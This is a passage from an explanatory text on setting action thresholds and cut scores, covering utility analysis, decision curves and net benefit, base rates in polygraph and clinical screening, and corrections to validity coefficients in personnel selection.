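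Even for a single employer, extra output is not all profit. Cabrera and Raju describe corrections from the 1980s for variable costs, tax and the lower value of money that arrives later. If 30 cents of each extra dollar remain after variable costs and a quarter of that goes to tax, the employer's $1.68 million shrinks to about $380,000, which is still several times the cost of the test. The same line of research also produced a correction that can push the total above the original estimates, because an employer that uses a test year after year builds up a workforce of better-selected people.

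### Do the figures persuade managers?

Psychologists developed utility analysis partly to win managers' support, but it may reduce that support. In *The Futility of Utility Analysis*, Latham and Whyte (1994) showed 143 experienced managers a proposal for a valid selection procedure. Managers who also saw the utility figures supported it less, even though the figures showed substantial net benefits. In a second experiment, Whyte and Latham had an expert explain the analysis and answer questions, and support again fell. The expert, Steven Cronshaw, later suggested that the managers had felt they were getting a hard sell.

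Carson, Becker and Henderson (1998), in *Is utility really futile?*, failed to replicate Latham and Whyte's result in two studies with 145 and 186 participants. A clearer explanation of the figures had a low to moderate positive effect. Another team used Latham and Whyte's exact materials and also found no drop in support. But according to Cabrera and Raju, none of the replications found strong support for utility analysis either.

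Few managers use utility analysis. König, Bösch and colleagues (2013) surveyed 104 human resource managers in Switzerland for *Human resource managers' attitudes towards utility analysis* and found that only nine had ever used it. The best predictor of a manager's attitude was whether the results seemed plausible, while the method's complexity made no detectable difference. The managers' doubts were reasonable, given how much the corrections reduce many of the published sums. A break-even figure might be easier to accept, since a manager can believe that r is above .009 without believing in a gain of $1.68 million a year.

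## Where should the threshold for action be set?

The employer had 200 jobs to fill, so the number of jobs fixed the cut score. Many decisions have no such quota. A doctor, for example, can treat as many or as few patients as seems right, and so needs another basis for setting the cut score.

Suppose the employer also wants to prevent accidents. Five percent of its new workers will have a serious accident in their first year, and each accident costs the firm $10,000. A safety course costs $1,000 per worker and, to keep the example simple, always prevents the accident. The employer has a safety questionnaire with r = .30 and can train anyone it likes.

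### Costs set the threshold

Take a worker who has a probability p of an accident. If the accident would have happened, the course saves $10,000 and costs $1,000, so the benefit of acting, B, is $9,000. If it would not have happened, the employer has wasted $1,000, which is the harm of acting, H. Compared with doing nothing, training this worker is worth on average

p × B − (1 − p) × H.

The two sides balance when p equals

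p* = H / (H + B).

This is the action threshold. For the employer it is $1,000 / $10,000, or 10 percent, so the employer should train every worker whose risk is above 10 percent.

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published the formula in 1975 for doctors who must decide whether to treat a patient when the diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues explain in *The threshold model revisited* (2018) that it starts from four utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is. B is how much better treatment makes the outcome for a patient who has the disease, and H is how much worse it makes the outcome for a patient who does not. *A Comparison of Decision Curve Analysis with Traditional Decision Analysis* (2021) gives an example from prostate cancer. A man without serious cancer has a utility of 1 if he avoids a biopsy and .95 if he has one. A man with serious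 cancer has a utility of .80 if a biopsy finds it and .35 if the doctor misses it. H is therefore .05, B is .45 and the threshold is 10 percent, the same as the employer's.

The formula does not include the validity coefficient, so a better or worse questionnaire would not change the employer's threshold. The costs set the threshold, and the score only moves a worker's probability towards or past it. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, add that the probabilities must be calibrated, meaning that about 10 percent of the workers assigned a risk of 10 percent must go on to have accidents.

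The effectiveness of the action does affect the threshold. If the course prevented only half of the accidents, B would fall to $4,000 and p* would double to 20 percent. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) make the same point in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, using the example of a drug that causes a serious side effect in 1 percent of patients. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, and a heart attack is as bad as the side effect, only patients with a risk above 10 percent should take it. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold is 5 percent.

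### From a threshold to a cut score

The employer sees scores, so it needs to know which score corresponds to a risk of 10 percent. Solving the normal model's formula for the score gives

cut score = (cut-off + √(1 − r²) × Φ⁻¹(p*)) / r,

where Φ⁻¹(p*) is the point on the bell curve that has a share p* below it. With a base rate of 5 percent the cut-off is 1.645, and Φ⁻¹(.10) is −1.28. The cut score is then (1.645 − .954 × 1.28) / .30, or about 1.41 standard deviations above average. About 8 percent of workers score higher.

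The next table repeats the calculation for courses that cost more or less. The third column, (1 − p*) / p*, shows how many unnecessary courses the employer should accept for each trained worker who would have had an accident.

| Cost of the course | Action threshold (p*) | False alarms worth one true case | Cut score | Share of workers trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 2% | 49 | −1.05 | 85% |
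| $500 | 5% | 19 | 0.25 | 40% |
| $1,000 | 10% | 9 | 1.41 | 8% |
| $2,000 | 20% | 4 | 2.81 | 0.25% |
| $5,000 | 50% | 1 | 5.48 | about 2 in 100 million |

The share falls so steeply because a weak score leaves nearly everyone's risk close to the base rate. A worker whose score is two standard deviations below average has a risk of about 1 percent, and one whose score is two standard deviations above average has a risk of about 14 percent. About 95 percent of workers have risks between those figures. A threshold inside that range divides workers into two sizeable groups, while one well outside it puts almost everyone on the same side.

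### A score has to carry somebody across

A score can therefore justify action only if it moves the probability across p* for at least one person. Among 1,000 workers, the highest scorer will typically be a little over three standard deviations above average and have a risk of about 24 percent. If the course costs $5,000, the employer should not train even that worker. The questionnaire then doesn't affect the decision, even though a correlation of .30 among 1,000 people is statistically significant by any conventional standard.

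Conversely, a much weaker questionnaire can change the decision for far more people than a stronger one, depending on where the threshold falls. With r = .10 and a $500 course, the employer should train the top 47 percent of scorers. With r = .60 and a $5,000 course, it should train only about 3 workers in 1,000.

The same rule applies when the probability starts above the threshold. If the course costs $200, the base rate of 5 percent is already above the threshold p*, so without a questionnaire the employer should train everyone. The questionnaire is useful only for excusing the bottom 15 percent.

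*The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter on evaluating medical technology, applies this to patients with typical angina, chest pain closely linked to exertion. About 90 percent of men with this history have coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises the probability to 98 percent, and a normal one lowers it to 76 percent. Most doctors would start medical treatment at a probability well below 76 percent, so neither result would change their decision to treat. The chapter also reports that many doctors would give anticoagulants to a patient with as little as a 5 to 10 percent chance of a clot in the lung if an allergy ruled out the definitive test. A fairly weak sign could change their decision about a patient whose risk was near that range.

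Statistical significance matters less here than people expect. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg imagine somebody hurrying home with records of two bus routes, one averaging 30 minutes and the other 35. The traveller should take the faster route even if the difference is not significant, because there is no reason to prefer the slower one. They accept that confidence intervals can help show whether more research is needed, but that is a separate question from what to do today. The employer might also test some workers further before deciding, an option that Pauker and Kassirer (1980) added in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*.

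### Net benefit

With the $1,000 course, the employer trains about 80 of every 1,000 workers, of whom about 10 would have had an accident. It spends $80,000 and saves $103,000, so it gains about $23,000. If it trained all 1,000, it would spend $1 million to save $500,000.

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a way to make this comparison when nobody can put a price on the outcomes. It needs only the threshold, because the threshold already implies how many false alarms are worth one true case. The net benefit of a policy is

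net benefit = (true cases acted on / N) − (false alarms / N) × p* / (1 − p*),

where N is the number of all cases. The formula is much older than its use in medicine, since according to *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds* the philosopher Charles Peirce first published it in 1884.

At p* = 10 percent, each false alarm counts for one ninth of a true case. The employer's true cases are 1.03 percent of all workers and its false alarms are 6.93 percent, so the net benefit is .0103 − .0693 / 9, or about .0026 per worker. This equals the net benefit of finding 2.6 future accident victims per 1,000 workers without training anybody needlessly. Training nobody has a net benefit of 0, and training everybody has a net benefit of .05 − .95 / 9, or about −.056. A perfect questionnaire would have a net benefit of .05.

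| Action threshold (p*) | Train nobody | Train by score | Train everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | .0315 | .0306 |
| 5% | 0 | .0131 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | .0026 | −.056 |
| 20% | 0 | .0001 | −.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −.90 |

The score's net benefit is highest at a threshold of 2 percent, but the employer could get nearly all of that benefit by training everyone. The score adds the most at a threshold of 5 percent, which equals the base rate, because without the score the employer would have no reason there to prefer training everyone to training no one.

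A decision curve plots these columns, with the threshold on the horizontal axis and net benefit on the vertical. The best policy at any threshold is the one with the highest line there.

A test can detect most cases and still be worse than acting on everybody. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers, and diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) gives a hypothetical example of 100 men with raised levels of a protein that can indicate prostate cancer. Doctors would normally biopsy all of them, and 25 have a serious cancer. A new marker is positive in 72 men, including 22 of the 25. A doctor who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one serious cancer has a threshold of 10 percent. At that threshold, using the marker has a net benefit of .164 and biopsying everyone has a net benefit of .167, so the doctor should ignore the marker.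 At a threshold of 20 percent, using the marker has the higher net benefit, .095 compared with .0625.

*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that a score beats acting on nobody if the outcome is more common than p* among the people it flags, and beats acting on everybody if the outcome is less common than p* among the people it clears. The marker cleared 28 men, and 3 of them (10.7 percent) had a serious cancer, so a doctor with a threshold of 10 percent should biopsy those men too.

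Net benefit also reveals errors that a correlation misses. Dividing every predicted risk by 10 would leave the correlation with the outcome unchanged, but a man with a 40 percent risk of cancer would be told his risk was 4 percent and might refuse a biopsy. *A Comparison of Decision Curve Analysis with Traditional Decision Analysis* reports a similar problem with a prostate risk calculator. It ranked men reasonably well but underestimated low risks, and over much of the range of thresholds doctors would have done better to biopsy everyone than to use it.

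The calculation so far assumes that the score is free. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg suggest asking how many people one would be willing to test to find one true case if the test were perfect. If the answer is 30 people for a scan, the analyst subtracts 1/30 from the net benefit. The employer can compare the gain with the cost directly. The gain of $23,000 per 1,000 workers is $23 per worker, so a questionnaire that costs more than that is not worth giving.

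### Counting an outcome twice

The formula is easy to misapply because p must be the probability of the same event on which B is based. Djulbegovic and colleagues illustrate the mistake with patients who have had a blood clot and might keep taking an anticoagulant. In the trial they use, 7.1 percent of patients on placebo had another clot, compared with 1.3 percent of those on the drug, a reduction of 81 percent. They put the added risk of major bleeding at 4.8 percent. We will assume for now that a bleed is as bad as a clot.

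One way to apply Pauker and Kassirer's formula is to divide the harm of 4.8 percent by the benefit, which is 81 percent of 7.1 percent. That gives a threshold of 83 percent, and hardly any doctor waits for a probability that high. The benefit, B, is an average over patients who have the disease, so it already reflects that most of them will not have another clot. If the doctor takes "the disease" to mean another clot, the small chance of a clot is counted twice, in both p and B.

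Djulbegovic and colleagues avoid this by treating the disease as the tendency to form clots, which all these patients certainly have. Patients should then take the drug if their risk of another clot is above 5.9 percent (4.8 percent divided by 81 percent). The average patient in the trial had a risk of 7.1 percent, so should take it.

The two thresholds are consistent, since 83 percent of 7.1 percent is 5.9 percent. The error is comparing a patient's risk of a clot with a threshold meant for the probability of a diagnosis. The employer would make the same error if it used the risk of an accident as p but calculated B from the average saving across trained workers, most of whom would never have had an accident.

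### Who should set the costs?

According to studies that Djulbegovic and colleagues cite, most people regard a bleed as about three quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4 percent. Some would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, which lowers their threshold to 0.3 percent. Two patients with the same 3 percent risk can therefore both be right to make opposite choices.

For a decision that affects mainly one person, that person's values should count most. Wynants and colleagues note that doctors and patients tend to judge outcomes differently, and that the patients' judgments ultimately matter more. They recommend giving patients the estimated risk where there is time to discuss it, so that patients can apply their own thresholds. When public money is at stake, they would count costs to society as a whole, such as lost work.

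The employer's case is harder because the firm pays for the course, but the worker suffers most of the harm from an accident. If the total harm to firm and worker is $50,000 instead of $10,000, the threshold falls from 10 to 2 percent, and the employer should train 85 percent of its workers instead of 8 percent, even though the questionnaire is the same. An employer that counts only its own losses will set the threshold too high, and so will an AI developer that pays for a safeguard while other people bear the harm the safeguard would prevent.

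People who disagree about how bad each kind of error is may still agree on whether to use a score. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg recommend choosing a range of thresholds that reasonable people might hold and comparing policies across that range. Their example is a urologist who would do about 10 biopsies to find one serious cancer, a threshold of about 10 percent. Some of the urologist's colleagues would biopsy at a risk of 6 or 7 percent, but nobody should go below 5 percent, partly because about 4 percent of biopsies cause an infection. Some older patients might agree to a biopsy only if their risk were at least 15 percent, but few would refuse one above 20 percent. The range is therefore 5 to 20 percent. If one policy has the highest net benefit across that range, people can choose it without agreeing on a single threshold.

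For the employer, a reasonable range of thresholds might be 2 to 10 percent. Throughout that range, using the questionnaire is better than training nobody or training everybody, as long as the questionnaire is cheap enough. The firm and the workers' union could agree to use it and still argue about the cut score.

Researchers need to choose the range of reasonable thresholds before they look at the decision curve. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg warn against using the curve to choose the threshold, as researchers do when they find that a model works best between 30 and 40 percent and then advise patients to act in that range. A model's usefulness at some threshold is no evidence that the consequences of wrong decisions justify that threshold for anyone.

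Some researchers prefer a single number to a curve. One option is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) explains that this amounts to averaging the loss from wrong decisions over every threshold from 0 to 100 percent. Critics object that no doctor would use most of those thresholds, so Flores and colleagues propose averaging only over a plausible range. The resulting score is convenient for ranking models but doesn't show where in the range a model fails.

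Doctors rarely use any of this at the bedside. In *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi (1999) looked back at Pauker and Kassirer's paper and gave some reasons: people have a poor grasp of probabilities, they find utilities hard to measure, and doctors dislike weighing costs because they fear that a patient will get second-best treatment. These difficulties are real, but a doctor who refuses to weigh costs still has to decide which patients to treat.

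### Cut scores with hidden costs

Any cut score implies a threshold, and therefore a ratio of costs, whether or not the person who chose it had one in mind.

A common choice is the cut score that classifies the most cases correctly. This treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so the threshold is 50 percent. The employer would maximise accuracy by training nobody. It would classify 95 percent of its workers correctly but give up the $23,000 it could have gained. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. At two of the conferences, accuracy was the most common way to evaluate yes-or-no classifiers. The researchers point out that in criminal sentencing, maximising accuracy treats a wrongful imprisonment and a wrongful release as equally bad.

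For women with an ovarian tumour, Wynants and colleagues estimate that the benefit of detecting a cancer is 16 times the harm of a false alarm, which gives a threshold of about 6 percent. The threshold that minimises misclassification in their data is 31 percent. The error rates they report imply that among 1,000 women, about 410 of whom have cancer, raising the threshold from 6 to 31 percent would spare about 140 women an unnecessary intervention but miss about 41 more cancers. That is between 3 and 4 interventions avoided for each extra missed cancer, but by their estimate it would take at least 16 to justify missing one.

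Another popular rule picks the cut score with the highest Youden index, which is the share of true cases flagged plus the share of other cases cleared, minus one. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that the costs this rule implies depend on how common the outcome is, because it gives the two groups equal weight whatever their sizes. The rule effectively sets p* equal to the base rate. At the employer's base rate of 5 percent, it implies that one true case is worth 19 false alarms, and at 20 percent it implies 4, even if accidents and courses cost the same in both settings. If the employer followed this rule with the $1,000 course, it would train the top 40 percent of scorers and lose about $76,000 per 1,000 workers.

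Others choose a round number. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* gives the example of two intensive-care risk scores that use a cut-off of 3.5 milligrams per decilitre for creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove. Round numbers are easy to remember and apply consistently, but they can expose patients to avoidable risk if the best cut-off is a different number.

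The employer might likewise decide to train everyone who scores at least one standard deviation above average. In the normal model, a worker with exactly that score has a 7.9 percent risk of an accident, so the employer would be acting as if an accident cost about $12,600 instead of $10,000. It would train 16 percent of its workers instead of 8 percent and gain about $14,000 per 1,000 workers instead of $23,000. Anyone who inherits a cut score can calculate the costs it implies in the same way and decide whether they agree with them.

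## When does a rare outcome defeat a weak score?

An employer that predicts no worker will have an accident is correct for 95 percent of its workers, and a test can't easily beat that record. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, warned psychologists about this problem and argued that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate alone.

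The employer's safety questionnaire, with r = .30, fails this requirement. Suppose the employer flags the top 5 percent of scorers. In the normal model, 1,000 workers divide up as follows:

| | Would have an accident | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 7 | 43 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 43 | 907 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 50 flagged workers, 7 (14 percent) would have an accident, nearly three times the base rate. The other 43 are false alarms, and the employer also misses 43 of the 50 workers who would have an accident. That makes 86 errors, compared with 50 if it flags nobody. Flagging the top 20 percent catches about 20 of the 50 true cases, or 40 percent, but produces 180 false alarms and raises the total to 210 errors.

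Much better tests can fail in the same way. Meehl (1956), in *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*, imagines a test that correctly identifies 85 percent of psychotic patients and wrongly flags 15 percent of the others, in a setting where 10 percent of patients are psychotic. Per 1,000 patients, the test produces 15 misses and 135 false alarms, for a total of 150 errors. A clinician who ignored the test and called nobody psychotic would make 100.

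Vrieze (2016), in *Base Rates and Bayes’ Theorem*, calls this alternative "betting the base rate" and gives figures for one scale of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. If 45 percent of people have the condition, the scale classifies 88 percent correctly, compared with 55 percent for betting the base rate. If only 16 percent have it, both methods classify 84 percent correctly, but the scale's accuracy drops to 74 percent with a lower cut score.

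### How strong a flag has to be

Meehl and Rosen also worked out when a positive result is more likely to be right than wrong. Let P be the base rate, T the share of true cases that the test flags, and F the share of other cases that it flags. Correct flags then make up P × T of all cases, and false alarms make up (1 − P) × F. The correct flags are in the majority if

T / F > (1 − P) / P.

The left side is the likelihood ratio, how many times more common a flag is among true cases than among others. The right side is the odds against the outcome before testing. Westbury (2010), in *Bayes' Rule for Clinicians*, writes out the algebra that Meehl and Rosen only allude to.

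For the employer's top 5 percent, T is 14.3 percent and F is 4.5 percent, so the likelihood ratio is about 3.2. It would have to be 19 for half of the flags to be right. Raising the cut score doesn't help in practice, because almost no worker scores high enough to have an even chance of an accident. To reach a ratio of 19 while still flagging the top 5 percent, the employer would need a questionnaire with r slightly above .80.

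The likelihood ratio also gives the probability that a flagged case is a true one, because multiplying it by the odds before the test gives the odds after a flag. A base rate of 5 percent is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by a ratio of 3.2 gives odds of about 1 to 6, so about one flagged case in seven is a true case.

Vrieze applies the same test in two clinics. It flags 87.5 percent of patients who have a disease and 10 percent of those who don't, so its likelihood ratio is 8.75. In a clinic where a quarter of patients have the disease, a patient with a positive result has a 74 percent chance of having it. In a clinic where 1 percent have it, the chance is 8 percent, so a doctor who learned to trust the test in the first clinic would greatly overestimate the risk to a patient who tests positive in the second.

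*Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* found that many surgeons make this kind of mistake, neglecting base rates to some degree. One of its scenarios concerns a possible fracture of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. Before the scan, the patient has a 5 percent chance of a fracture. The scan detects 85 percent of fractures and clears 75 percent of uninjured wrists, so a positive result raises the chance only to about 15 percent, almost the same as the risk of an accident among the employer's flagged workers.

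### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applies this reasoning to the lie detector, which records heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning. It calculates the results of two cut-offs for a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, 10 of whom are spies.

| | Cut-off that catches most spies | Cut-off that limits false alarms |
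|---|---|---|
| Employees who fail the test | 1,606 | 41 |
| Spies among them | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees among them | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |

The stricter cut-off would put about 200 loyal employees under suspicion for every spy it caught. The more lenient one would classify more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly but miss 8 of the 10 spies. Even the lenient cut-off fails by Meehl and Rosen's standard, because declaring everyone loyal would be correct 99.9 percent of the time.

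For these figures, the Council assumed that the polygraph had an accuracy index of .90, which means that a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90 percent of the time. The employer's questionnaire would score about .68 on the same index. The Council thought that real screening was highly unlikely to reach .90, so the actual choice would be worse than the one in the table.

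The main problem is the base rate. If the agency gave the same test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of whom were guilty, 83 to 98 percent of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the cut-off.

The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph's accuracy was "insufficient to justify reliance on its use in employee security screening". It accepted that testing might still deter spies or prompt confessions, because people believe that the polygraph works. But that belief is also dangerous when it leads officials to trust anyone who passes, and the Council found that security officials widely believed passing cleared a person of suspicion. With the lenient cut-off, about 1 in 1,250 employees who pass is a spy, compared with 1 in 1,000 of all employees tested, so passing is hardly any evidence of loyalty.

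The US Department of Energy, whose laboratories the Council had considered, later cut its testing programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people reduces the number of false alarms, but it makes a positive result more likely to be correct only if spies are more common in the smaller group.

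### When most flags can be wrong

Meehl and Rosen's comparison with the base rate treats every error as equally bad, and their condition for a positive result amounts to an action threshold of 50 percent. Meehl conceded in a footnote that one kind of error may be worse than the other, in which case the formulas need to include how many times worse it is.

When the employer flags the top 5 percent of workers, it gets six false alarms for each true case, so acting on the flags is worthwhile if the benefit in a true case is more than six times the harm of a false alarm. For the $1,000 safety course, the benefit is nine times the harm. The employer therefore gains about $21,000 by training the 50 flagged workers, even though it makes more errors than it would by training nobody.

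The harm done by each kind of error can matter more than the rarity of the outcome. In a set of slides, Vrieze considers patients who have suicidal thoughts and a plan but deny that they intend to act on it, and puts their risk of suicide at about 1 percent. Vrieze then gives the two errors invented weights. If an unnecessary hospital stay counts as 100 and a suicide that a stay would have prevented counts as 225, the doctor should send the patient home. If they count as 1 and 1,000, the doctor should admit the patient, although 99 out of 100 such admissions will be unnecessary.

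A flag that is usually wrong can still justify a second look, such as another interview, a repeat test or closer monitoring, because these actions do little harm when the flag is wrong and are easy to stop. A doctor might likewise splint a wrist with a 15 percent chance of a fracture, because a few weeks in a splint is a minor burden compared with a badly healed bone.

The same flag cannot justify dismissal or punishment. An agency that fired everyone who failed the polygraph would lose about 200 loyal employees and their skills for each spy it removed. The National Research Council advised any agency that uses polygraph screening to treat a positive result only as a reason for a detailed investigation, not as grounds for action against the employee.

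A follow-up review can in effect punish the person under review if nobody finishes it. The Council cites a commission led by William Webster, a former director of the FBI, which reported that the CIA had once accumulated several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. The officers were in practice suspended, some for years, and the effect on morale was devastating.

### A cheap test before an accurate one

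A second assessment is most useful when it is much more accurate than the first. Suppose the only safety course available costs $5,000, so the action threshold is 50 percent and the questionnaire alone does not justify training anyone. But the employer can pay an assessor $100 to watch a worker for a morning. The assessor flags 90 percent of workers who would have an accident and 5 percent of those who would not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 18.

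An assessor who sees all 1,000 workers flags 45 of the 50 true cases and about 48 other workers. Slightly more than half of the flags are wrong, so the training loses money even before the employer pays for the assessments.

Now suppose the assessor sees only the top 20 percent on the questionnaire. That group has 200 workers, about 20 of whom would have an accident. The assessor flags 18 of those 20 and 9 of the others, so two thirds of the flags are right.

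| Policy | Workers trained | True cases among them | Gain per 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the questionnaire alone | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Assess everyone | about 93 | 45 | −$112,500 |
| Assess the top 20 percent | 27 | 18 | $27,000 |

The employer makes money only by using both tests, and only if the questionnaire costs less than $27 per worker. The questionnaire is useful here because a high score only has to justify an assessment. Sending a worker to the assessor is profitable if the worker's risk is above about 7.4 percent, which is true of roughly the top 19 percent of scorers.

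The drawback is that 30 of the 50 true cases never reach the assessor. An employer more concerned about missing cases would lower the questionnaire's cut score and pay for more assessments.

The calculation also assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If the assessor sees the questionnaire first, or if nervous people do badly on both tests, a second flag adds less than the likelihood ratio suggests. If the tests are independent, a positive result on a second test with a likelihood ratio of 14 raises the probability of disease from 74 to 98 percent in Vrieze's clinic where a quarter of patients have the disease, and from 8 to 55 percent in the clinic where 1 percent do. Vrieze warns that valid, independent tests are rare.

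Doctors often screen people with an imperfect test because they can follow it with a better one. The National Research Council pointed out that the polygraph has no such follow-up. Even investigators as accurate as the employer's assessor would only narrow the 1,606 employees who failed the polygraph to about 87, of whom 7 would be spies. Screening for an outcome that rare would need a third stage or a far more accurate second one.

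### Why the extremes are different

A correlation is calculated across all cases, so the rarest ones have very little influence on it. Suppose that 1 worker in 1,000 is a saboteur whose safety record is four standard deviations worse than average, and who answers the questionnaire carefully enough to get exactly the average score. Adding these saboteurs to the workforce lowers r from .300 to .298. That difference is too small for any study to detect, yet the questionnaire would be useless for finding saboteurs.

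Even if the normal model is correct, a weak score identifies a smaller share of cases when the outcome is rarer and the group of top scorers is equally small. With r = .30, the top 5 percent of scorers include 14 percent of the people with the worst 5 percent of outcomes. That share falls to about 6 percent when both groups are limited to 1 percent, and to 1.5 percent when both are limited to 0.1 percent.

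Real scores may do better or worse than that. Allred's two invented groups had the same correlation, but high scorers all performed well in one group and performed at every level in the other. A study of 1,000 people can't show which pattern holds among the top 0.1 percent, because it includes only one person in that range. The National Research Council also used a simple normal model for its polygraph figures and warned readers not to take them literally, though it thought any credible alternative would give numbers of the same order of magnitude.

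Extreme cases may also differ from the cases that researchers study. The Council based its estimates of polygraph accuracy on 57 studies, all about specific incidents and most about mock crimes. The people who lied in the laboratory had little to lose, whereas a spy has a strong reason to practise countermeasures. The Council feared that these would work best for the people who posed the most serious threats.

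The only real remedy is evidence about the rare cases. If the outcome affects 1 person in 1,000, researchers have to follow about 50,000 people to observe about 50 cases. They can instead compare the scores of known cases with other people's, but known cases may not be typical. For example, the spies an agency has already caught may be the ones who were easiest to catch.

### When nobody knows the base rate

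Meehl and Rosen complained that studies of clinical tests almost never reported base rates. For security screening, the National Research Council says that nobody ever knows the actual base rate.

Without a base rate, the employer can still rank its workers by score, but it can't turn a score into a probability to compare with its action threshold. Researchers can often measure the likelihood ratio anyway by testing a group of known cases and a group of known non-cases. But if the two groups are the same size, the test will look far better in the study than it is in use. With a likelihood ratio of 3.2, about 76 percent of the flags in such a study would be right, compared with 14 percent in the employer's workforce.

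The employer can calculate the base rate of accidents above which training the flagged group is worthwhile. With an action threshold of 10 percent and a likelihood ratio of 3.2, that rate is 3.4 percent. The employer then has to judge only whether the actual base rate is higher, which is much easier than estimating it exactly.

Rough limits on how rare an outcome is are sometimes enough to settle a decision. The National Research Council notes that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history, and considers the rate of major threats in security agencies almost certainly far below 1 percent. At the stricter cut-off, the polygraph in its example has a likelihood ratio of 5. Even if 1 percent of employees were spies, about 95 percent of those who failed would be loyal, so dismissing everyone who failed would be wrong at any plausible rate. Whether to investigate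 them is harder to decide, because there would be about 20 false alarms for each spy caught if 1 employee in 100 were a spy, and about 2,000 if 1 in 10,000 were.

Meehl knew of an outpatient clinic that had treated about 5,000 patients in eight years without a suicide, and he doubted that its psychologists should spend skilled time scoring tests for suicide risk. The true suicide rate could still be above zero, because even a rate of 3 in 5,000 would produce no suicides among 5,000 patients about one time in twenty. At that rate, a test sign with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise a patient's risk to 0.6 percent. That may be too low to justify hours of testing for every patient, but it is high enough to justify asking a patient who already shows the sign directly about suicide. If the clinic started to admit sicker patients, its record would no longer be a reliable guide to their risk.

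## How far can the coefficient itself be trusted?

The calculations so far have assumed that the employer's r is .30. In practice, researchers have to estimate r, usually by correlating current employees' scores with their supervisors' ratings. Such studies tend to underestimate r, and attempts to correct for this have often overestimated it. The coefficient can also change once people start to act on the score.

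### Why observed correlations are too low

Supervisors' ratings are a noisy record of performance, which lowers r. Their reliability is the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same workers, and the correction for it, already mentioned, is

corrected r = observed r / √reliability.

In one large set of studies, the US Employment Service's ability test correlated .28 with ratings on average. If the ratings have a reliability of .60, dividing .28 by the square root of .60 (.775) gives a corrected correlation of .36. Test scores contain errors too, but researchers don't correct for those because employers have to hire on the scores as they are. Assuming a high reliability for the ratings is more cautious, since a low one produces a larger correction.

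Range restriction also lowers r. Suppose the employer hires the top 200 of its 1,000 applicants on their marks alone and correlates marks with ratings a year later. The hires all have high marks, with a standard deviation only .47 times that of the applicants. In the normal model, the correlation among them is about .145, although it would be .30 among all applicants. If U is the applicants' standard deviation divided by the hires', the correction is

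corrected r = U × r / √(1 + (U² − 1) × r²).

Here U is 1 / .47, or about 2.14, and the formula turns .145 back into .30. A researcher who needs both corrections should apply the reliability correction first, because the reliability estimate also comes from the people who were hired.

### How corrections went too far

The second formula requires the spread of scores among applicants, which most studies don't have. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that about 80 percent of validity studies tested current employees. Researchers who pooled such studies had usually taken U from the few that tested applicants and applied it to all the studies.

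That is a mistake because the employees were usually hired by some other method, such as an interview. Hiring by interview narrows the spread of test scores only to the extent that interview ratings and test scores are correlated. The highest correlation Sackett and colleagues could find between different kinds of selection method was about .50. Even with a correlation that high, hiring the top 30 percent by interview leaves the standard deviation of test scores at .90 of its original value, so the correction should raise r by only about a tenth.

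The corrections in use were much larger. For interviews, researchers knew U in 14 of 245 studies, where it averaged 1.47. Applying that average to every study raised the validity of structured interviews from .37 to .51. For the Employment Service's test, John Hunter estimated U at 1.5 by pooling workers from many jobs, which raised the test's validity from .36 to .51. In a later set of 264 similar studies, U was only 1.06.

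Other researchers inferred U from the share of applicants hired, which works only if the employer chose on the test alone. In data from 174 American colleges, the colleges made offers to 62 percent of applicants on average. Inferring U from that share would give 1.54 for the SAT admissions test, but the actual figure was 1.2.

The next table compares the validity estimates from Schmidt and Hunter's influential 1998 summary with the revised estimates from Sackett and colleagues. Validity also varies between settings, so the last column gives the value it should exceed in nine settings out of ten.

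| Predictor | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Exceeded in nine settings out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | .51 | .42 | .18 |
| Job knowledge tests | .48 | .40 | .23 |
| Life-history questionnaires with data-based scoring | .35 | .38 | .26 |
| Work samples | .54 | .33 | .21 |
| Cognitive ability tests | .51 | .31 | .13 |
| Integrity tests | .41 | .31 | .05 |
| Unstructured interviews | .38 | .19 | −.01 |

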